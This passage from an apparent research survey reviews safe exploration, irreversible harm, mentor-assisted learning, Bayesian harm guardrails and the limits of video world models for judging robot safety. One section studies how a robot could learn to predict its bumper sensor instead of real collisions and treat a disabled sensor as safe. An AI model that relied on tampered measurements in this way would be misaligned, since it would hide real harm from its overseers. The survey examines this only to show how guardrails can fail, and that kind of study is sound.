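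Newer experiments support the same division of labour. Vignola and colleagues gave two agents the same recorded data and removed pessimism from one. In simulation, the agent without pessimism earned a similar reward but did not reliably stay within the budget, and on the real race car it incurred higher costs during training. A safe start was therefore not enough to keep the agent safe once it began to change its policy.

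Wendl and colleagues tested what happens without prior knowledge of the task. They made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by chance by halving its radius. SOOPER learned the task when its bold policy started as a copy of one trained on the larger goal. When the bold policy started from scratch, it failed to learn within 200 episodes, although the agent could still fall back on the same safe policy. Another agent, which started with the trained policy but had only a hand-written braking rule as its backup, stayed within the budget and learned more slowly than SOOPER.

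These results suggest that prior knowledge contributes more than pessimism. It provides the first safe policy and the initial calibration of the models, and in the navigation task it determined whether the agent learned at all. Pessimism became important as the agent moved beyond what its prior knowledge covered. No experiment has varied both on the same task, so the evidence doesn't show more exactly how much each contributes.

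The pessimism in ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL also differs from the risk aversion in premise 3. All three guard against the worst plausible model but are risk-neutral about the environment's randomness, because their budgets limit expected cost. Their success is evidence for being cautious about the model and setting a separate limit on harm, but it provides little evidence about whether CVaR or a similar score would keep an agent safe.

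Prior knowledge can also shift harm to an earlier stage, which is not included in the safety results. ActSafe's 200,000 unpenalised steps amount to 200 full episodes. The recorded data for SBSRL's simulated tasks came from a policy that was allowed to be unsafe. On the real car, SOOPER's first policy came from a simulator that engineers built from known physics, and that policy later collected the data for a second version of the experiment. An agent could not obtain its first safe policy in any of these ways in a workplace with no good simulator, no safe records and no period when accidents are acceptable.

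## Irreversible harm and hazards missing from every model

A harm budget for each episode makes sense only if another episode can follow. Someone can repair a crashed robot and put it back at the start, but some accidents allow no reset. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot recover, whatever it does later, so entering one even once permanently lowers what the agent can achieve.

Whether a state is a trap depends partly on what help is available. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm cannot get the object back, but a person can. Their agent learns to detect such states and call for help when it enters one. Calling for help cannot undo a fatal crash, however. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair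 some errors that they cannot reverse.

### Two doors

Most guarantees for learning agents limit regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. By this standard, an agent learns successfully if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Agents usually achieve this by trying everything and keeping what works, which is acceptable only if the harm from each bad try is limited.

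*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-action example why this fails when there are traps. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 per step forever, and the other to a shaft where it earns 0 forever. Nothing the robot can observe beforehand indicates which door leads to the shaft.

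If the robot picks the left door with probability q, it falls with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding the fall. Over T steps, the expected regret in the worse world is at least T/2, so the average regret per step stays at least 1/2 however large T is.

Risk aversion does not help the robot choose between the doors either, because a planner that assigns equal probability to both worlds gives the doors the same CVaR. If the robot could also stay in the corridor and earn 0.2 per step, a sufficiently cautious planner would keep it there. The robot would survive but earn 0.8 less per step than behind the good door, again without end. To do better, it needs information it can get without opening a door, such as a resemblance to doors it already knows or advice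 from someone who has been inside.

### Why a guarantee of optimality leads to destruction

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal that seems to avoid the problem. An agent meets it if, in the long run, it does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets it because it can do no better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent is in danger if it is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. If the real environment never reaches a point from which the agent could get nearly maximal reward forever, then every event either happens to the agent or becomes inaccessible to it. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer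 destroy itself if it tried, which the paper calls incapacitated.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any behaviour that the agent has tried only a limited number of times. Some computable environment matches everything observed so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try.
2. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in that environment cannot give up on the behaviour. It therefore repeats every computable behaviour without end, as long as the circumstances for it keep recurring.
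3. If one of these behaviours destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.0045% after 10,000.

The theorem covers only agents whose guarantee holds in every environment. An agent that rules out some environments in advance, or permanently stops testing certain actions, avoids the theorem's conclusion but loses the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs hypotheses by their probability, can stop testing an action without any special rule. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives nothing forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth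 at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and may never get the larger reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter regard this as reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

### Planning for the worst of the leading hypotheses

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not explore on its own initiative. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

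The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy, and let the mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs. It defers if that policy would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever the worst-case value of every available action is zero.

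Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ, and c_E is the relative prior weight of a pessimistic twin of that model. The twin matches the true model exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

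Until E happens, the twin and the truth predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. Because the truth generated the data, the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent consults, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

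This addresses hazards that nobody has recorded, because the agent always keeps a model in which the unprecedented event is ruinous. CVaR cannot reweight a crash that has zero probability under every model. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, but a program within the computing limits that define the set of models must be able to recognise it from the agent's history and latest action.

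The agent must be extremely cautious. If the true model has a prior of 0.01 and the twin a tenth of that, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999. Harmless novelties also have pessimistic twins, so a robot this cautious would enter a new aisle only after the mentor had gone first. A period of mentor-led steps can raise the true model's probability and so relax the requirement on β. A pessimistic agent can still do better than imitate its mentor. If a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent provably ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

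The theorem assumes that the true world-model is in the set. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption very weak by including every world-model that a program can approximate, but nobody can compute with such a set, and their agent is tractable only with very simple models.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over worlds. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

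The agent needs to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to others, so it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the added risk of catastrophe is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each by a coin flip. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. The mentor never gives an answer in at least 90% of the sections, and in those the agent is wrong half the time. Each wrong action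 adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such patchworks, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that don't match the mentor's answers. Before taking an action that a candidate recommends, it finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks the mentor for help if that situation is too far away. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With both in place, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero as runs get longer.

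The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must earn reward in a world with traps and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward counts as regret on every later step. The agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help both still go to zero.

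*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor. The agent can either follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0 and no information. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation. Its reward can change only gradually with distance from that situation, but can become arbitrarily negative far away. The agent follows the policy within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, except where evidence already shows that the policy does harm, and abstains everywhere else.

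If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero. The trusted distance grows with the length of the run, so the agent limits the size of its mistakes but still makes some. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no method succeeds when every situation lies far from the familiar one. The policy might be excellent or ruinous there, and the loss from finding out could exceed the reward from the whole run.

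### A committee of plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, separate judging harm from choosing actions. Their guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Their argument assumes that one of several theories of the world is correct. If the highest risk that any of these theories predicts is 2%, the true risk is at most 2%, even though nobody knows which theory is correct.

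Some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail ranks them by probability. A theory stays on the committee if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the committee's highest estimate never falls below the true risk of any action. The proof uses the same fact as Cohen and Hutter's, that the true theory's probability rarely falls far below its prior, and it holds even when the agent's behaviour changes what data it collects.

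One experiment tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, where any reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. A 95% guarantee required α to be below 0.00005, so a theory could stay on the committee with a probability of only about 1 in 20,000. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories, a method that has no guarantee.

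A guardrail's risk threshold matters as much as its risk estimate. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action, because an agent that takes 25 such actions has a 93% chance of dying.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the committee's guarantee both require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that this is unrealistic for complex environments. A short list of possible worlds makes the calculation feasible but almost certainly omits the real one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell don't make this assumption about the world, but they make a similar one about the mentor, whose policy must belong to the class of policies that the agent considers.

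When the true theory is missing from the models considered, the theory closest to it can still be badly wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues note that in this case, if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, belief concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of overall predictive error.

Suppose the warehouse robot really crashes on 1 trip in 1,000, and a slow lift delays half of its trips. It considers two theories, both false:

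| | Crash probability | Probability of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Theory A | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Theory B | 0.001 | 0.6 |

Theory B is exactly right about crashes, but delays are common and crashes are rare, so nearly all the evidence concerns the lift. After 1,000 trips, the data typically favour theory A by more than a million to one, and more data would widen the margin. Theory B then drops off the committee even with α as low as 0.00005, leaving theory A, which understates the danger tenfold.

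A hypothesis may protect the agent if it is right about harm or errs on the side of caution, even if it is wrong about everything else. The proofs give this some support, since the pessimistic twin restrains Cohen and Hutter's agent. However, a cautious hypothesis protects the agent only while it keeps enough probability, and theory B lost its probability for reasons unrelated to crashes.

If the robot judged both theories only by their predictions of crashes, theory B would survive. It would lead the other theory by a factor of four after one crash in 1,000 trips, and trail by a factor of about two and a half after none. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for bounds of this kind, based on partial theories that resemble the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, and list this as an open problem. Someone would also have to decide which observations bear on harm. For example,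 a slow lift might matter if it leaves a crowd waiting beside the shelves.

### Recorded harm and real harm

A theory can be right about harm only if harm is defined. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs a source of data about when harm has occurred, though not a written rule, and they leave building that source to future work. They suggest that a system could learn to interpret descriptions in ordinary language and keep considering several interpretations where the wording is ambiguous.

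A robot can also learn to predict its sensor's signals instead of the hazard the sensor is meant to detect. Suppose a switch in the robot's bumper records collisions. One theory predicts collisions, and another predicts signals from the switch. As long as the switch works, the two theories make identical predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the switch breaks, the theory about signals predicts the records better and gains probability, although the theory about collisions is the one that matters. A robot that relied on the theory about signals could treat a state with a disabled switch as safe.

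With a small enough α, both theories will probably stay on the committee until the first failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the switch as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. This protection depends on the recording having worked until then.

Cohen and Hutter avoid having to define harm by guarding against every kind of event that has not happened before, harmful or not. Their theorem therefore does not protect against a kind of harm that has already happened once.

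### How often to ask, and whom

In theory the agent asks less and less, but the rate can fall extremely slowly. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's bound, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these values:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps needed to reach 10% |
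|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 37% | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less often. But a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a robot that works from images unless a much simpler description of its situation is available. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking approaches zero, but they don't establish how quickly, or whether the agent ever stops asking.

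The one experiment among these mentor papers is more encouraging. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an agent called Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of being a permanent trap. Mentee defers to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. The grid was tiny, though, and Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it could still enter a trap while acting on a wrong belief.

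The agent must also recognise when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm measures distances between situations exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Plaut also reports a test in the video game CoinRun, where an agent had trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the wall. The two best rules for deciding when to call a mentor were simple. One asked when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations, including an ensemble, did no better than asking at random. Random asking works in this test because the agent loses nothing by reaching the wrong place first, which would not be true if that place were a shaft.

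All of these guarantees are weaker if the mentor makes mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure the agent against the mentor, so if the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, an agent with a regret of 0.01 has an 89% chance. If the mentor is sure to fail eventually, matching it does not make the agent safe. They suggest perhaps avoiding applications where no mentor is almost perfectly safe. With Cohen and Hutter's agent, a single mistake by the mentor can also set a precedent for harm that the agent would otherwise have avoided.

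The mentor can be mediocre at the task, however. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent in a world with finitely many states can learn to act optimally from a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The mentor also does not have to recognise danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that a person may never carry out a long and dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when a machine proposes it. An agent could safely copy such a mentor but could not rely on the mentor's approval of its plans.

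## Whether learned models stay reliable in complex environments

The theorems about mentors and safe exploration are easiest to apply when a few numbers describe each situation, as with a pendulum or a cart balancing a pole. A robot that works from camera images in a kitchen or a warehouse needs a much larger model. The argument for cautious planning assumes that the model predicts harm well enough, that its uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong, and that it represents the hazards that matter. These assumptions are hard to satisfy in such complex environments.

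### What complexity adds

Schneider's cart had four state variables, while a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. If a model learns to predict all of them, most of its training signal comes from background such as walls and tabletops, and an error in the few pixels that show a person's hand hardly changes the average prediction error.

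Small errors in a learned model matter when objects touch. When a gripper closes on a cup, a few millimetres determine whether the cup rises, tips over or slides away. Part of the state is also hidden. A camera doesn't show whether a box is full or what is behind it, so the same image can precede different outcomes. Other people and robots also react to what a robot does, so a model trained on recordings of people walking around a slow robot may not predict how they will behave around a fast one.

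A complex environment has many hazards that each occur very rarely, so thousands of hours of training recordings can still lack a particular one, such as a person reaching for the same object as the robot.

### From state variables to video

Chua and colleagues' ensembles predicted a robot's positions and velocities directly. Later systems handled images by compressing them first. PlaNet, an early latent world model, searched for actions in the compressed space, while the later Dreamer agents trained a policy on rollouts in that space. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this line of work up to Dreamer 4 and describes how it is converging with research on video generators.

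A video generator becomes a dynamics model when it is conditioned on actions. Engineers take a network trained on huge numbers of ordinary videos and train it further on robot recordings. Given the current camera image and a planned movement, it predicts the next camera images. The network can learn from the ordinary videos about objects that the robot has never handled. Cosmos 3 (2026), one of the newest base models, processes language, video and actions in a single network.

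*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned model that can run for more than ten minutes without breaking down, generating 15 images a second on a single consumer graphics card. Training it required about 600 recorded episodes per task, which one person collected in six hours. Policies trained on demonstrations from the simulator performed about as well as policies trained on the same number of real demonstrations.

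However, video that stays stable for ten minutes is not necessarily accurate for that long. Wang, Syed and their co-authors measured accuracy against real recordings over 19 seconds. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish a video whose images fit together from one that is consistent with a single underlying world. If a cup passes behind the robot's arm and never reappears, each image can follow smoothly from the last even though the cup has ceased to exist.

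### Predicting how often a robot succeeds

The main evidence that video models predict real behaviour comes from tests of robot policies. A policy acts inside the model, a person or a program judges the resulting video, and researchers compare the success rate with the policy's success rate on a real robot.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras and compares the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. In familiar scenes, across five tasks and 80 scene-instruction combinations, the model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

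The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the policy to handle, and built the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The videos also showed a reason for the failures, with the policy reaching for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so the model distinguished less well between the policies in those scenes.

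*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole test. Eight policies acted in a video model for 30 seconds per run, starting from images in RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials. The 4,186 runs took 100 hours of computing on a single high-end processor. A language model that can interpret images scored each run from 0 to 5, giving partial credit for progress, including in runs where the video itself went wrong after the robot had reached the right object.

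*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested six policies from the same benchmark in 90 sessions each. The success rates predicted by its model differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This test was easier than the other two studies' tests in one respect, because the model received each session's sequence of actions and only had to predict the results. In the other two studies, the policy responded to generated images, so a wrong image could also lead to a wrong action.

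| Study | What it compared | Judge | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy in four kinds of changed scene | People | 0.86 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, partial credit | GPT-4o | 0.989 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, partial credit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, success or failure | GPT-4o | 0.901 |
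| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, success or failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.876 |
| Tu and colleagues | Six policies, success or failure | GPT-5 | 0.983 |

These correlations are high, but each comes from only a few data points. With eight policies, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.901 runs from 0.54 to 0.98. The result also depends on the choice of scoring rule and judge.

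Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena results. This shows that the model ranked the policies in much the same way after the edits, but not that it predicts what would happen in those places, because nobody ran the robots in a real mine or spacecraft.

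The direction of the error also varies. Choromanski and colleagues' model underestimated success, while Wang and Syed's simulator slightly overestimated it on three of four tasks, even though its starting positions came from the training distribution. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the success rate a video model predicts is a conservative estimate.

### Videos that look right but ignore the action

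A planner needs a model that predicts what a particular action would cause, but a model can lose this ability while its videos still look convincing. Several of the same studies found this problem during training.

Jeon and colleagues found that training a model on its own rollouts can help limit the accumulation of errors, but their model's videos followed the actions less closely, even though they stayed plausible. Each recorded action belongs to a real situation. Once the generated situation drifts away from the recording, the model learns to associate the action with a result it would not have had in that situation. They therefore let the model generate only one step at a time during training and mixed in real images. Without the real images, a standard measure of video error for the wrist camera rose from 231 to 294.

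Tu and colleagues found that a written description of the task can have the same effect. If a model is given the description "put the cup on the plate", its video may show the cup reaching the plate even when the robot's movements would have missed it. They replaced all descriptions with two fixed sentences, one for videos of people and one for videos of robots. When they rewarded their model only for physical plausibility, it tended to produce movements that contradicted the actions, or nearly motionless scenes, which break no physical laws.

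The gap between appearance and movement is especially large when a model is used with a new robot. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a 2.3-billion-parameter video model to a different two-armed robot and 50 new tasks, all in simulation. Before any further training, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for scene consistency but less than 0.001 on each of three measures of the robot's motion, so a person glancing at the videos could have missed how bad they were. Training on 6,248 recordings of the new robot raised scene consistency only to 0.90, whereas the motion scores rose to between 0.07 and 0.14.

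### From average success to one harmful action

Ranking policies by average success is much easier than predicting whether one action will cause harm, because errors can cancel in an average. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions, a model that wrongly predicts ten failures and ten successes still predicts the correct success rate, even though it is wrong about 20 of the 90 sessions.

The correlation between predicted and true success rates also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the model's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is then 25/√(25² + 5²) = 0.98. With the same model errors, the correlation for candidate actions whose true success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points is 2/√(2² + 5²) = 0.37.

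A learned model is harder to rely on when a planner searches for its highest prediction. If the planner picks the best of 300 such candidates, its choice is predicted to be about 16 points better than average but is actually only about 2 points better. The policies in these studies had not been optimised against the video models, so the high correlations are little evidence of how those models would perform when a planner's search exploits their errors. Planners using smaller latent models have found such errors within a few dozen search steps.

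One experiment by Tu and colleagues comes closer to planning. At each decision, a robot policy proposed four short action sequences, their video model predicted the results, and a second model chose the sequence whose video looked most successful. On a simulated benchmark with 90 tasks, this raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%, a difference of two tasks if the robot attempted each task once. So despite the correlation of 0.983 between policies, choices between actions did not improve much. The video model is not necessarily the reason, because the four proposals may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the second model may have chosen badly.

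A high score in Jeon and colleagues' study also doesn't show that the robot acted safely, because the scoring rule measures progress toward the goal and deducts nothing for damage. The judge receives one image per second, so a short impact can fall between two images. If the robot succeeds in the first half of a run, the judge never examines the second half. A robot that put the cup on the plate and then knocked over a glass could get a full score.

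Even a very accurate predictor of harm would raise mostly false alarms when judging single actions, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the model correctly classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless actions. In 100,000 actions, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 999 harmless ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about 10 times out of 11.

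Choromanski and colleagues used their model to look directly for unsafe behavior by generating scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of the bottles was unsafe to handle. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team staged both scenes with real props, the robot behaved as the model had predicted.

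A video model is valuable here because nobody could safely try thousands of such scenes with a real hand. However, checking the harms that a model predicts can reveal only its false alarms. To find the harms it misses, researchers would have to examine harmful events that it did not predict. The model also had trouble with contact between small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

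### Few recordings of failure

Robot data sets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, since people record them to teach robots what to do. A model that uses these data sets is trained on many examples of a gripper lifting a cup but few of a gripper dropping one. Wu and colleagues list rare events among the open challenges for video world models.

Tu and colleagues tested six existing video models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs by real robots. To check whether a generated video followed the robot's actions, they trained a network to infer the actions from the video and compared the inferred actions with the real ones. All six models had a larger error on the failed runs. The increase was only 1% for Cosmos 3 but 60% for OSCAR, the most accurate of the six overall. Tu and colleagues suggest that such models remain biased towards successful outcomes even when the actions lead to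 failure. This bias is worse for a planner than the opposite one, because it makes bad actions look good.

Their remedy creates failures without recording any:

1. Take the actions from a successful demonstration.
2. Alter them, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm to one side.
3. Let the video model generate four possible results.
4. Score each result for how closely it follows the altered actions and how physically plausible it looks. A second AI model judges plausibility from a checklist.
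5. Train the video model to favour the results with higher scores.

Before this training, the model sometimes left a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had opened, but afterwards the cup fell. The action error fell from 0.376 to 0.336 on failed runs and from 0.334 to 0.328 on successful ones, which closed most of the gap between them. But OSCAR's error on failed runs was 0.712, so most of the model's advantage over earlier models predated this training. That advantage came from the first stage of training, which used a large collection of human hand videos and robot recordings.

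Even with more computing, the method also could not supply facts that are in neither model, such as how much force breaks a particular cup or how slippery a particular floor becomes when wet. The checklist can reject a floating cup because the judge model already contains the fact that cups fall. The altered actions are variations on successful ones, so they produce ordinary mistakes at a table but would not produce events such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

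Another possible approach is to learn from play. Wang and Syed recorded people playing freely with the robot as well as completed tasks. Play is an easy way to learn how ropes tangle and mugs tip over, but it is unsuitable for learning about accidents that injure people.

### How many trials it takes to show that harm is rare

Harmless trials provide much weaker evidence of safety than most people would expect. If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires

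n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, the result is 2,995, so an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a harmful event to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial causes harm, the number rises to about 4,700. For small p, the number of harmless trials needed is about 3/p, so showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million.

By this standard, the studies above include few trials. If one policy completed all 80 of Choromanski and colleagues' familiar scenes without harm, this would show only that its harm rate was below 3.7%. At two minutes each, 3,000 crossings of the warehouse would take 100 hours, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

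The result would also apply only to the policy used in the trials. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so harmless trials of an earlier policy do not directly test the current one. This is a particular problem for safe exploration, where the safety claim covers every episode of learning. An engineer would have to test something that stays fixed, or rely on a model to use evidence from one policy to assess the next.

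A video model can easily generate 3,000 runs, and Jeon and colleagues generated more than that in 100 hours of computing. But the runs measure how often harm occurs in the model, which may not reproduce every kind of harm. If the model shows only half of the real harmful events, 3,000 harmless runs rule out a real rate of 2 in 1,000 but not 1 in 1,000, and if it shows none of them, the runs put no limit on the real rate.

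To use the simulated runs, an engineer has to know what share of harmful events the model reproduces. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90% takes 29 real harmful events, and the model must reproduce all of them. If harmful events occur in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary trials, a robot would need about 29,000 trials to produce that many. Staging accidents with props, as Choromanski and colleagues did, is far quicker. However, people can stage only the hazards they have thought of, so a good result would not show whether the model represents the others.

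### Confidence estimates for video models

If a video model's mistakes could be detected, a planner could at least avoid plans that depend on them. Ensembles are the usual way to detect mistakes in smaller models, but running several video models with billions of parameters each usually takes too much compute. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead trained a small additional network that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small part of each compressed image, it estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold.

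The training uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimated probability q and the outcome, where 1 means accurate and 0 means inaccurate. If a part is accurate 70% of the time, the expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, while claiming certainty would give 0.30. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper, and it rewards the network for reporting the true probability.

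On test videos from the same data set, the estimates were well calibrated. When they were overlaid on the video as colours, they often marked the right places. In one video, a carrot that did not exist appeared in the robot's gripper, and the network assigned low confidence to that area. It also assigned low confidence to areas hidden behind the robot's arm.

But the link between confidence and error was weak. Two versions of the method had correlations of −0.373 and −0.172, whereas a perfect warning signal would be close to −1. In a third version, the correlation had the wrong sign until Mei and colleagues limited the analysis to smaller errors. A well-calibrated model can still have this weakness. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. RWM-U's ensemble had the opposite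 fault, because disagreement among its models ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. A planner that subtracts a penalty from each plan's score needs both the ranking and the size to be accurate.

Most parts of the videos had only small errors, and the third version failed because it had too few examples of large ones. Collisions would also be rare, so estimates that are well calibrated on average may still be wrong for collisions.

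Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs with a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, a cluttered table or a towel attached to the gripper. As the videos deteriorated, the network's confidence fell in the affected areas. This is encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution. Mei and colleagues add that a model with a short memory can lose track of uncertain areas over time. Earlier mistakes then become part of the scene, much as Dreamer's latent rollouts drift back to familiar states.

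Liu and colleagues tested the same method in more detail, adapting it to their video model and its new robot and training the confidence network on a quarter of the new recordings. The confidence estimates ranked errors moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.54 for parts of images and about 0.6 for whole images and tasks. They were much worse at finding the largest errors. The 5% of parts with the lowest confidence and the 5% with the largest errors had an overlap of 0.13 (intersection over union), so the low-confidence group contained only about 23% of the worst errors.

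A rough ranking is enough to choose which tasks need more training data, and Liu and colleagues used one successfully for this. But the safety of a planner that must avoid harm depends on the model's worst errors. Liu and colleagues warn that predictions from such models should not replace real-world validation in safety-critical uses, particularly in unfamiliar environments.

### A learned model that trained a real robot

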